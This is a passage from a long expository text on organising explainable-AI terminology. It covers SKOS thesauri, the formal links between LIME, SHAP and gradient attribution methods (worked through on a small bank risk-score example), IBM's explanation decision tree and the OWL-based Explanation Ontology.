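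  skos:related ex:heatmaps.
```

ex:localSurrogates rdf:type skos:Concept;
  skos:prefLabel "local surrogates"@en;
  skos:scopeNote "Surrogates that imitate a model
    around one input."@en;
  skos:broader ex:surrogateModels;
  skos:broader ex:localExplanations.
```

Names that begin with "ex:" stand for web addresses, which identify the concepts whatever people call them. The tag "@en" marks English text, so an editor could add French or Italian labels to the same concept. As W3C points out, "broader" should be read as "has broader concept".

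The second entry doesn't list feature importance as a related concept, but software can add that link because "related" always holds in both directions. Software can also infer that "local surrogates" is a narrower concept than "surrogate models".

### What the thesaurus repairs

Synonyms are the easiest problem to fix. A developer who has read about "feature relevance" in one survey and "feature attribution" in another finds the same entry under either name. An editor can also add hidden labels, which a search can match but readers never see. W3C provides them for things like common misspellings.

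NISO's *Why Vocabulary Control* (2005) recommends adding qualifiers in parentheses when a word has several senses, like those for the two kinds of transparency. The bank's lawyer and developer would see two entries and could say which they mean. The fragment also separates "instance-based" from "example-based" explanations.

Some terms change meaning as authors borrow them from one another, as "meta-explanation" did. SKOS has a type of note for recording such changes. It also has links for matching concepts across vocabularies, with separate links for exact and close matches. An editor could match Samek and Müller's "surrogates" to "local surrogates" in the fragment, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' "simplification" is at most a close match for "surrogate models". Linking the taxonomies is safer than merging them because it leaves each author's classes intact.

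Finally, counterfactual explanations have two broader terms in the fragment, so its editor doesn't have to choose between the surveys' labels "example-based" and "local". If the editor adds LIME under both "local surrogates" and "feature importance", a developer can find it under either term.

A search for "surrogate models" will also find LIME if the software follows the links upward through "local surrogates". W3C provides the property "broaderTransitive" for this. It covers a concept's immediate parents and its more distant ancestors, while "broader" is reserved for direct links.

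### What "related" leaves out

The fragment has three pairs of related terms, and each pair is related in a different way:

| Pair | Actual connection |
|---|---|
| Local surrogates and feature importance | A local surrogate's weights can serve as feature scores |
| Heatmaps and feature importance | A heatmap displays feature scores as a picture |
| The two kinds of transparency | Both are about what people know of a system |

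A person who already understands the terms can guess how they are connected, but the people who most need a thesaurus can't. To a program, the three links are identical, so if a user asks it for ways to display feature scores, it has no basis for offering heatmaps and leaving out local surrogates.

The "related" link has no direction either, because W3C defines it as symmetric. If an editor marks SP-LIME and LIME as related, the link doesn't record that SP-LIME builds on LIME. It also doesn't show whether two methods give similar results, so a developer can't tell from it whether one could replace the other.

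SKOS allows editors to create more specific versions of its links. W3C gives the example of "cause" and "effect", which are both kinds of "related" but run in opposite directions. An XAI editor could similarly create "builds on" and "displays", and ordinary SKOS software would still treat both as "related". But somebody has to decide exactly what "builds on" means and apply it consistently to every pair of methods, which is a good part of the work of building an ontology.

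### Mistakes that nobody notices

Suppose an editor puts integrated gradients under "local surrogates". This is wrong, because integrated gradients never builds a second model. The scope note makes this fairly clear, and a person or a language model that reads it could spot the error. But in SKOS the note is just text, and no rule connects its content to the methods under the term, so the data remain valid.

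Software can detect a few other mistakes. According to W3C, a concept can't have two preferred labels in the same language, or use the same label as both preferred and alternative. Two concepts also can't be related if one is an ancestor of the other. For example, if LIME is under "local surrogates", which is under "surrogate models", marking LIME as related to "surrogate models" creates a contradiction.

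These rules govern how the entries fit together, not whether they are true. They are also lenient enough that an editor could make "surrogate models" both broader and narrower than "local surrogates" and still have valid SKOS. W3C notes that such loops may be a problem for many applications, but leaves detecting and handling them to the applications.

W3C's SKOS standard also provides no way to mark a thesaurus as complete. An editor can state that ten concepts belong to a vocabulary, but not that only these ten do. This makes sense on the web, where someone else may always publish more, but it means that software can't treat a missing entry as an error. For example, TCAV has no suitable place among the ten terms because it scores concepts, and if the editor forgets to add it, no check will detect the omission.

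## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are related

Kernel SHAP is LIME with particular settings. An editor can mark the two methods as related in a thesaurus or put them under one heading in a tree, but neither entry shows that one is a special case of the other. LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients have similar connections, most of which hold only under certain conditions.

### How LIME becomes SHAP

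LIME fits a simple model *g* to the outputs of the original model *f* on altered copies of an input *x*. In the general form that Ribeiro and colleagues give, *g* minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*)

This form does not specify the loss *L*, the kernel π<sub>*x*</sub> that weights the copies, or the regulariser Ω that penalises complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used squared errors, a kernel that shrinks exponentially with distance from *x*, and a limit on the number of features in the explanation.

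Lundberg and Lee call such choices heuristic and ask which ones would make *g*'s weights equal to Shapley values. They start from three properties that an explanation should have:

- *Local accuracy*: for the input itself, *g* gives exactly the same output as *f*.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

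They prove that if an explanation is a sum with one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's objective produces these values if the loss is squared error, the regulariser is zero and the kernel is

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)]

Here *M* is the number of features, *k* is the number kept in the copy *z*′, and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *M*. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. Losing three features therefore gives a copy the same weight as losing one, whereas LIME's usual kernel gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If a copy keeps all the features or none, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so *g* must match *f* exactly in both cases.

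A very small model shows the effect. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's risk score as

*f*(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(2*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is the number of unpaid loans and *b* is the number of late payments. ReLU, a function that most neural networks contain in some form, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. An applicant with one unpaid loan and three late payments gets a score of 4. If "removing" a feature means setting it to zero, there are four copies:

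| Copy | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Late payments kept | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Both kept | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With Lundberg and Lee's kernel, *g* has to give 0 for the first copy and 4 for the last, so its two weights must add up to 4. Fitting the middle copies exactly would take weights of 1 and 2, which add up to only 3. The kernel counts these two copies equally, so the best fit splits the missing 1 evenly, giving 1.5 for the loan and 2.5 for the late payments. These are the Shapley values, which average how much each feature raises the score when it is added first and when it is added second. The increases are 1 and 2 for the loan, and 2 and 3 for the late payments.

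Now suppose LIME uses no penalty and a kernel that halves a copy's weight for each removed feature. The best *g* then has weights of about 1.67 and 2.67 and a constant of about −0.44. It predicts 3.89 for the actual applicant instead of 4, so it lacks local accuracy.

The difference is small here, but Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's values for decision trees can be far from the Shapley values. They also asked people to divide the credit for the outputs of simple models. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone but only 2 for both together. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. This is decent evidence that Shapley values match what people consider fair shares, at least for models they already understand.

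Kernel SHAP is a special case of LIME's general objective, but not of the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. Sarpong and Commey point out that the regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes every possible copy. With 30 features there are over a billion copies, so in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample and approximates the Shapley values.

The result also depends on how the user replaces removed features. To fill in an unknown income, the bank could use the incomes of all its customers, or only of customers with the same job. The two approaches give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey's equivalence assumes the first. The label "computes Shapley values" in a database entry doesn't show which approach was used.

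### Four formulas for gradient methods

The relations among gradient methods are easier to see once their formulas are side by side. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the *bias*, then applies an activation function σ, such as ReLU:

output = σ(*s*), where *s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *bias*

The simplest of the four methods is *gradient × input*. It multiplies each input by the gradient at that point:

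score<sub>*i*</sub> = *x<sub>i</sub>* · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along the line from the baseline *x̄* by the input's distance from that baseline:

score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄<sub>i</sub>*) · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* dα

In the basic version of LRP, a neuron with relevance *R* gives each input a share in proportion to that input's part of the sum:

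share<sub>*i*</sub> = (*w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* / *s*) · *R*

Bach and colleagues include the bias in *s*, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance. Their epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

DeepLIFT's *rescale rule* does the same with differences from a reference input. If *s̄* is the neuron's sum for the reference, then

share<sub>*i*</sub> = (*w<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄<sub>i</sub>*) / (*s* − *s̄*)) · *R*

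where *R* for the final neuron is the change in the output, not the output itself.

These look like four separate procedures, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT with the rescale rule are both ordinary gradient calculations with one change. Wherever the calculation needs the slope of an activation function, they use a different number:

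| Method | Slope for each activation function | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | σ′(*s*), the slope at the input | *x<sub>i</sub>* |
| Basic LRP | σ(*s*) / *s* | *x<sub>i</sub>* |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (σ(*s*) − σ(*s̄*)) / (*s* − *s̄*) | *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄<sub>i</sub>* |
| Integrated gradients | σ′, with the whole gradient averaged along the line | *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄<sub>i</sub>* |

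### One applicant, two sets of scores

The bank's risk score is a neural network with a single neuron and a bias of −1, so all four methods can explain it. For the applicant with one unpaid loan and three late payments, *s* = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and the output is 4. For a baseline with no unpaid loans or late payments, *s̄* = −1 and the output is 0.

- **Gradient × input:** ReLU has a slope of 1 at 4, so the gradient is (2, 1). Multiplying by the inputs gives 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3.
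- **Basic LRP:** The loan contributes 2 of the 4 in the sum and the late payments contribute 3. Their shares of the relevance are (2/4) × 4 = 2 and (3/4) × 4 = 3. The bias gets −1.
- **DeepLIFT:** Between the baseline and the applicant, the sum rises by 5 and the output by 4, which makes the slope 4/5 = 0.8. The scores are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.
- **Integrated gradients:** At a fraction α of the way along the line, the sum is 5α − 1, which is negative until α = 0.2. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first fifth of the line and (2, 1) for the rest. Its average is (1.6, 0.8), and multiplying by (1, 3) gives 1.6 and 2.4.

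Gradient × input and LRP give (2, 3), which adds up to 5, although the risk score is 4. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give (1.6, 2.4), which adds up to 4.

If the bank drops the −1, the applicant's score becomes 5 and all four methods give (2, 3). The gradient is still (2, 1). LRP now divides by 5 instead of 4, and the relevance it distributes is also 5. For DeepLIFT, the sum and the output both rise by 5, so the slope is 1. For integrated gradients, the sum is positive along the whole line, so the average gradient is (2, 1).

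This agreement holds for any network of ReLU neurons without biases, whatever its size. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every sum in the network by the same number. No sum therefore changes sign between zero and the input, so the gradient is the same along the whole line and averaging it makes no difference.

Having no biases is enough for the methods to agree here, but it isn't necessary. If the bank adds 1 instead of subtracting it, the neuron is active from the start of the line and all four methods again give (2, 3).

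### Conditions that get lost

Ancona and colleagues proved two conditional equivalences for LRP with the epsilon rule, ignoring the tiny effect of epsilon:

- It gives the same scores as gradient × input if all the activation functions are ReLUs. The network may have biases.
- It gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every activation function is zero at zero.

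The bank's original formula satisfies the first set of conditions but not the second, so LRP agrees with gradient × input and differs from DeepLIFT. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also shows that LRP and gradient × input agree under the first set of conditions, but does so by comparing how the two methods distribute the effects of single inputs and of inputs acting together.

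Other papers sometimes leave out conditions when they repeat these results. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), in its summary of Ancona and colleagues' work, equates DeepLIFT with both LRP and gradient × input, given a zero baseline and activation functions that are zero at zero. It omits the condition about biases. The bank's formula meets the two stated conditions, yet DeepLIFT gives (1.6, 2.4) and the other two methods give (2, 3).

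It also leaves out the requirement for ReLUs in the case of gradient × input. For a single neuron with no bias, an input of 2 and a tanh activation, which is zero at zero and levels off at 1, gradient × input gives about 0.14 and DeepLIFT gives about 0.96. *Robust Explainability* (2021) shortens the claim further, stating without conditions that DeepLIFT's rescale rule "is equivalent to" gradient × input.

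Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, write that LRP stops matching gradient × input when a network has biases, though Ancona and colleagues allow biases. They probably mean different versions of LRP. Sarpong and Commey's basic rule leaves the bias out of the denominator. Applied to the bank's formula, it gives (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 and (3/5) × 4 = 2.4, which match DeepLIFT's scores instead. Bach and colleagues also let users redistribute the bias's relevance to the inputs. If a user splits the bias of −1 equally, LRP's scores become 1.5 and 2.5. LRP can therefore give three different sets of scores for the same applicant, so anyone claiming that two methods are equivalent has to specify the version as well as the condition.

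Lundberg and Lee give another condition under which LRP and DeepLIFT agree: every neuron's reference value is fixed at zero. Normally, DeepLIFT finds these values by running the reference input through the network, which is how *s̄* came to be −1. If a user sets *s̄* to 0 by hand, the slope becomes 4/4 = 1 and DeepLIFT gives (2, 3), like LRP. This condition changes how DeepLIFT works, whereas Ancona and colleagues' condition restricts the networks.

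### Approximately the same

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which have opposite labels in Speith's table, give identical results on the bank's formula. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each activation function separately and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. In larger networks their results can differ, because the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages.

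Ancona and colleagues tested how well the scores of various methods predict how removing groups of features changes a model's output. They used image and text models, and drew a hundred random groups of each size for each of about a thousand inputs per dataset. DeepLIFT was usually a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients, but it failed on a type of text network in which neurons multiply each other's outputs.

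They illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1) · ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>), whose output is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes 0.75 of the difference to *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.25 to *x*<sub>2</sub>. With Ancona and colleagues' formula, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the difference.

Sarpong and Commey list this same pair as equivalent for very small changes to the input, provided that the network has no skip connections (links that bypass a layer), attention or several other components. They attribute the result to Ancona and colleagues, who describe DeepLIFT as an approximation and support this with experiments, so "approximates" is the safer entry for a database. Today's language models rely on attention and skip connections, so even the approximation needs to be tested again on them.

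Whether the methods agree can depend on the data as well as the network's design. Ancona and colleagues proved that all four methods agree on a linear model, and so does *occlusion*, which sets one feature at a time to zero and measures the change in output. This equivalence crosses Søgaard's classes, which he had said was impossible. It also holds for a network that behaves like a linear model on a particular task. One shallow network for judging film reviews nearly did, because each word contributed to its output almost independently of the others.

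### Five types of relation

These examples call for at least five relations, each with its own meaning:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Special case of | Integrated gradients is a special case of path methods |
| Equivalent under a condition | Basic LRP and gradient × input are equivalent if all activation functions are ReLUs |
| Uses | Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's way of passing multipliers back through a network |
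| Approximates | DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients |
| Applies to | Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, a common type of image model |

The *special case of* relation is the closest to a tree's "is a kind of", because facts about the general method also hold for the special case. Sundararajan and colleagues define path methods as those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients is the special case that uses the straight path. For the bank's applicant, a path that adds the loan first and then the late payments gives scores of (1, 3), and the opposite order gives (2, 2). Every path method's scores add up to the change in output, so an ontology needs to record this fact only once, for path methods in general.

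Facts about a special case may not hold for the general method. Integrated gradients is the only path method that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the model. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that methods with other paths keep the main properties of integrated gradients, except possibly this symmetry.

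Path methods also connect integrated gradients to SHAP. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are averages of the attributions from all the paths that add one feature at a time. The applicant's Shapley values, (1.5, 2.5), are the average of (1, 3) and (2, 2). Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still differ a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

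The relation *equivalent under a condition* is symmetric, and two such links can be joined only if all their conditions hold at once. For example, LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, and to DeepLIFT with a zero baseline in networks without biases whose activation functions are zero at zero. ReLU is zero at zero, so gradient × input is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero baseline in ReLU networks without biases.

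*Approximates* links can't be joined in this way, because small errors can add up to a large one. A *uses* link is even weaker evidence about results. For example, Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward procedure but defines the multipliers by Shapley values, so its scores can differ from DeepLIFT's. *Applies to* links a method to a type of model rather than to another method. A program can use this relation to remove unsuitable methods before comparing the rest.

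### How to attach a condition to a relation

In an ontology, a property normally links two things. It can express "LRP is equivalent to gradient × input", but not the condition "if all activation functions are ReLUs". To include the condition, an ontology can represent the equivalence as its own entity and attach the condition to it, just as a bank creates a record for a loan and attaches the borrower, amount and date.

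An ontology's author can treat an equivalence in the same way, by turning it into an object with properties of its own. Ancona and colleagues' two results might look like this:

```
ex:equivalence1 rdf:type ex:ConditionalEquivalence;
  ex:method ex:basicLRP;
  ex:method ex:gradientTimesInput;
  ex:condition ex:onlyReLUs;
  ex:provedBy ex:AnconaEtAl.

ex:equivalence2 rdf:type ex:ConditionalEquivalence;
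  ex:method ex:basicLRP;
  ex:method ex:deepLIFTRescale;
  ex:condition ex:zeroBaseline;
  ex:condition ex:noBiases;
  ex:condition ex:activationsZeroAtZero;
  ex:provedBy ex:AnconaEtAl.
```

Each object names exact versions of the methods, so an author who leaves the bias out of LRP's denominator can add a separate object for that version without contradicting these two. Sarpong and Commey's prose list of reductions already has nearly this structure, since each entry gives the methods, the assumptions and a source.

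Suppose a developer wants to replace LRP with something simpler for a ReLU network with biases. A program could check the network against the conditions and recommend gradient × input, because the first object applies. It could not guarantee that DeepLIFT would give the same scores, but it shouldn't conclude that they will differ either, since the bank's formula with +1 has a bias and all the methods agree on it. The object therefore needs another property to record whether its conditions are only sufficient or also necessary.

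The program also needs a record of where each condition can be checked. A zero baseline is a setting the developer chooses, and the type of activation function is part of the network's design. The developer has to run the network on film reviews to test whether it behaves like a linear model on them.

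## The Explanation Ontology: explanation types defined by logical conditions

An ontology can define classes by logical conditions, so that a program can work out what belongs in them. In 2020, researchers from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM published the Explanation Ontology, which defines types of explanation this way. They meant it partly as an improvement on a taxonomy that IBM had published a year earlier as a decision tree.

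### IBM's decision tree

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit with eight explanation methods. To help people choose a method, Arya and colleagues arranged the possibilities as a tree of questions. In one of their examples, a bank has rejected a loan applicant called Bob, who wants to know why and what he could change. His path through the tree looks like this:

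1. *Static or interactive?* Bob needs a single explanation, not a dialogue, so he takes "static".
2. *Data or model?* He is asking about the model's decision, so he takes "model".
3. *Local or global?* He only cares about his own application, so he takes "local".
4. *Self-explaining or post-hoc?* The bank already has its model, so he takes "post-hoc".
5. *Samples or features?* He wants an explanation in terms of his own profile, so he takes "features".

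The path ends at the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which finds a minimal set of features that is enough to produce the decision and a minimal set that would change the decision if added. A loan officer who wants to compare an approved applicant with similar people answers "samples" at the last step and arrives at ProtoDash, which selects representative cases. The tree has a question mark wherever the toolkit has no method for a branch. Arya and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the tree is complete.

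The tree is easy to use, but it gives little information about the methods at the end of a path. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all belong at the end of the same path as CEM. A developer who follows that path learns that these methods are all local, post-hoc and about features, but not that a counterfactual explanation would show Bob what to change and LIME's weights would not.

In *Explanation Ontology*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) make two objections to the tree. One is that it leaves out the requirements of end users. The tree has no place to record who Bob is or what he asked. The objection is still a little unfair, because Arya and colleagues start from what applicants, loan officers and executives need, and they describe those needs in the text around the tree.

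The other objection is that the tree lacks a "semantic mapping" of its terms, a statement of how they relate to one another. This is a good point, because the toolkit itself uses "directly interpretable" in two ways. In the tree, the phrase describes a model that most people can understand, but in the toolkit's code, which predates the tree, it only means that a method doesn't use a surrogate. As a result, TED, a method that learns from explanations written by experts, is "self-explaining" in the tree and "directly interpretable" in the code.

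### From a general pattern to an ontology

For the concept of explanation itself, Chari and colleagues reused a design pattern, which is a small piece of ontology that other authors can build on. Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2015), in *An Ontology Design Pattern to Define Explanations*, had surveyed how six disciplines, from philosophy to linguistics, understand explanation. They concluded that an explanation has five parts:

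- The *explanandum* is the event to be explained.
- The *explanans* is the event that explains it.
- The *situation* is the context that connects the two.
- The *theory* is the general principle behind the connection.
- The *agent* is whoever produces the explanation.

Tiddi and colleagues give the example that people search the web for the actor Daniel Radcliffe only at certain times. The release of a new Harry Potter film explains this, because Radcliffe plays the main character (the situation) and actors appear in films (the theory). Some of the films came out during the under-20 football World Cup, so the tournament also correlates with the searches, but nothing connects it to Radcliffe, so it is a coincidence rather than an explanation. The formal pattern requires an explanans, an explanandum and a situation, but not a theory, which their own software could not yet supply.

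The pattern has no place for the AI method behind an explanation or for the user who receives it. Chari and colleagues therefore kept its class "explanation" and added others around it. The main ones would apply to a rejected loan like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of a decision | "Your income is too low for this loan" |
| System recommendation | The AI system's output | Reject the application |
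| Knowledge | What the system or the user knows | The bank's lending rules |
| Object record | The data on whatever the decision is about | The applicant's file |
| AI task | The reasoning that produces the output | Predicting whether the applicant will repay |
| AI method | The technique that carries out the task | A neural network |
| User | The person who receives the explanation | The applicant |
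| Question | What the user wants to know | "Why did you reject me?" |

Named relations connect these classes. An explanation *is based on* a system recommendation and knowledge, and it *addresses* a question that a user *asks*. An AI task generates the recommendation using an AI method.

The Explanation Ontology has a separate class for the form of an explanation, such as text or a picture. Chari and colleagues criticise Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for often treating types of explanation and forms of presentation as the same thing. With the separate class, "visual" is no longer an alternative to "local" or "feature relevance".

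### Nine types of explanation

From a review of the literature, Chari and colleagues took nine types of explanation, each of which answers a different kind of question. At the bank, the questions might be:

| Type | Question |
|---|---|
| Case-based | Which similar applicants got the same decision? |
| Contextual | Which wider circumstances affected the decision? |
| Contrastive | Why did the system recommend rejection and not approval? |
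| Counterfactual | What if the applicant earned £45,000? |
| Everyday | Why does the decision make sense, in ordinary terms? |
| Scientific | Which studies support the decision? |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if the bank followed the recommendation? |
| Statistical | What percentage of similar borrowers repaid their loans? |
| Trace-based | What steps did the system take? |

LIME and SHAP are not on this list because the ontology mainly classifies explanations, not the methods that produce them. A method can contribute to several types of explanation, and a single explanation may need several methods. The ontology helps developers decide what kind of explanation to offer, whereas iSeeOnto is used to choose a method.

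### One definition, line by line

Chari and colleagues wrote the definitions in OWL, the W3C's language for ontologies. Tetherless World's *Catalog of Explanation Types*, on the project's website, gives the conditions for all the types. The definition of a contextual explanation looks like this, slightly rearranged:

```
 1  Class: ContextualExplanation
 2    SubClassOf: Explanation
 3    EquivalentTo:
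 4      (isBasedOn some SystemRecommendation)
 5      and (
 6        (isBasedOn some (ContextualKnowledge
 7          and (inRelationTo some Situation)))
 8        or
 9        (isBasedOn some (ContextualKnowledge
10          and (inRelationTo some ObjectRecord))))
```

In plain words:

- **Lines 1 and 2:** There is a class of contextual explanations, and all of its members are explanations.
- **Line 3:** The conditions below work in both directions. Every contextual explanation meets them, and anything that meets them is a contextual explanation.
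- **Line 4:** It is based on at least one system recommendation, such as "reject the application". "Some" always means "at least one".
- **Line 5:** It also meets at least one of the next two conditions.
- **Lines 6 and 7:** It is based on contextual knowledge about a situation, for example that unemployment is rising in the applicant's town.
- **Line 8:** "Or" allows both conditions to hold.
- **Lines 9 and 10:** It is based on contextual knowledge about an object record, for example that the applicant's file dates from before a change of job.

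In prose, the catalog also describes contextual explanations as referring to information *other than* the explicit inputs and output, but the formal definition includes no such condition. Whether rising unemployment counts as context or an ordinary input depends on whether it belongs to the class "contextual knowledge", so the hard part is deciding what belongs to that class.

### What a reasoner can infer

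A *reasoner* is a program that derives what follows logically from an ontology and the data people enter. If a developer enters an explanation without choosing its type, but links it to the bank's rejection and to contextual knowledge about unemployment, the reasoner will classify it as contextual.

The reasoner can also combine several definitions. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024) present version 2.0 of the ontology in a second article called *Explanation Ontology*. In its example, from a system that recommends meals, one reason to eat spiced cauliflower soup is that cauliflower is in season. The ontology's definition of "environmental context" covers the seasonal characteristics of a food, so the reasoner concludes that the season is context without the developer having to label it, and then concludes that the explanation is contextual.

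A reasoner that works correctly always assigns the same classes to the same entries, which no survey's prose definitions can guarantee. But the result can be surprising. In another example, a system that analyses health questionnaires explains which questionnaire has the most representative patients. The reasoner classifies this explanation as contextual too, because patients take part in questionnaires and the ontology counts that as part of their environment. Chari and colleagues admit that this is "less obvious". The classification is also hard to reconcile with the prose definition, since the questionnaires are the data the system analyses, not outside information.

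Some definitions are too broad. Suppose a rejected applicant writes a complaint, and a clerk records that it is based on the bank's decision and on contextual knowledge about unemployment. The complaint meets every condition from line 4 onward, so the reasoner classifies it as a contextual explanation. Adding membership of the class "explanation" to those conditions would prevent this.

Tetherless World's condition for counterfactual explanations is broader still, requiring only a recommendation that used knowledge about an object record. Nearly every loan decision uses the applicant's file, so LIME's weights for Bob's rejection would count as a counterfactual explanation, even though they don't show what would happen if his income were different.

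The catalog also lists the same conditions for counterfactual and data explanations, and a second shared set for six types, including everyday, fairness and safety explanations. If the ontology itself contained these conditions, a reasoner would treat the six types as one class with six names. The repetition is probably at least partly a copying mistake on the website, because Chari and colleagues describe a different condition for one of the six.

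A reasoner processes only the links that a developer has entered, not the explanation itself. So even with perfect definitions, it can't determine whether an explanation is true, faithful to the model or easy to understand.

### Overlaps, gaps and missing facts

A reasoner doesn't assume that classes are mutually exclusive or jointly exhaustive. If an author wants either property, the ontology has to state it.

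A *disjointness axiom* states that two classes have no members in common, such as dogs and cats in the W3C's example. Without one, a reasoner allows overlap, which is usually right for types of explanation. According to the ontology file, *Explanation Ontology* (Das, Gruen and colleagues, 2022), simulation-based explanations can have elements of statistical and trace-based ones, so declaring these types disjoint would create false contradictions. Disjointness is more useful for classes such as "user" and "system recommendation". If a developer accidentally enters Bob as both, a reasoner can detect the mistake only if the ontology declares the two classes disjoint.

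A *covering axiom* states that a class has no members outside the listed subclasses. For example, an author could declare that every explanation belongs to at least one of the nine types. A reasoner could then put an explanation in the ninth type once it had ruled out the other eight.

A covering axiom would formally state that every explanation belongs to at least one of the listed types, but the list could still be incomplete. Version 2.0 added six types from a survey by Zhou and colleagues: data, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance. A responsibility explanation identifies who built the system and whom to contact for a human review. If a covering axiom had applied to the original nine types, a reasoner would have had to infer that a responsibility explanation belonged to one of them.

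OWL also makes the *open-world assumption*, which means that a missing fact is unknown, not false. If a hospital's records don't mention a penicillin allergy, it would be dangerous to conclude that the patient has none. Many ordinary databases instead treat a missing fact as false, as when we conclude that a flight doesn't exist because it isn't in the airline's timetable.

Suppose a developer enters an explanation in the Explanation Ontology with its contextual knowledge but forgets to link it to the recommendation required by line 4 of the definition. The reasoner still classifies the explanation as contextual and doesn't report an error. Under another axiom in the ontology, every explanation is based on some system recommendation, so the reasoner infers that one exists even though nobody has named it.

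Line 4 is therefore redundant for anything a developer has already entered as an explanation. In a draft of the article on version 2.0, Chari and colleagues relax the line to allow an object record instead of a recommendation, but this makes no difference for such entries.

For the same reason, a reasoner can't conclude that an explanation is *not* contrastive just because its entry lacks a contrast, since someone may add one later. A developer can find incomplete entries by querying for explanations without a named recommendation, or by using SHACL, a separate W3C language for checking data, which can treat missing information as an error.

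### Drug A or drug B?

Chari and colleagues tested their ideas on a system that helps doctors treat diabetes. They first asked three diabetes specialists what support they needed, then built a prototype and watched clinicians use it to work through a complicated patient's case. More than half the time, the clinicians needed everyday or contextual explanations. The everyday ones often consisted of "clinical pearls", small pieces of practical knowledge that doctors gain from experience.

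One clinician asked the prototype why it preferred one drug to another. Tetherless World's *Exemplar Use Cases* omits the real explanation, which is hard to follow without the whole case, and gives a simplified version with drugs A and B. In the ontology, the explanation has these parts:

1. The question is "Why Drug B over Drug A?"
2. A deductive task uses two pieces of knowledge: the patient has high blood sugar, and the guidelines prefer drug B.
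3. The task produces two recommendations: drug A is not sufficient for this patient, and the guidelines recommend drug B.
4. A contrastive explanation is based on both recommendations and addresses the question.

A program can follow these links from the answer back to the evidence, which it couldn't do with a category name like "contrastive". The ontology only provides slots for the parts of an explanation, and a developer has to fill them.

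The example also contains an inconsistency that a reasoner can't detect. A contrastive explanation needs a *fact*, which led to the actual recommendation, and a *foil*, which the ontology defines as a fact that *would have led to* the alternative, here drug A. But Chari and colleagues label the patient's high blood sugar as the foil, although it *ruled out* drug A. In a loan example for version 2.0, they use "foil" for factors that would reverse the decision, which fits the definition. The reasoner accepts both of these nearly opposite uses because it only checks that there is a foil.

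### Five questions and their answers

A *competency question* is a question that an ontology should be able to answer, and developers use such questions as tests. Chari and colleagues chose five that the designer of an AI system might ask:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which AI models can generate trace-based explanations? | Knowledge-based systems and decision trees |
| Which questions can a counterfactual explanation address? | Two examples: which other facts the system has about the patient, and what would change if the main problem were the patient's fasting blood sugar |
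| What are the components of a scientific explanation? | An AI task that generates it, a recommendation, and evidence from a study or a scientific method |
| If a system has ranked medications by abductive reasoning, which explanation can it give? | A contrastive one |
| Which type suits a question about numerical evidence on patients taking a drug, and how can the system produce it? | Statistical, by running an inductive task with clustering |

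A designer could use these answers. For instance, the one about scientific explanations shows that the system will need access to medical studies. But the test is weak, because the people who wrote the questions also wrote the ontology. In their article on version 2.0, Chari and colleagues report that none of the five questions needs a reasoner; the queries look up information they have already entered.

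This kind of test can't show that an entry is wrong. For example, asking what other factors the system knows about isn't a counterfactual question by the ontology's own definition, because it doesn't propose a different input. The ontology still passes, since it returns the expected answer.

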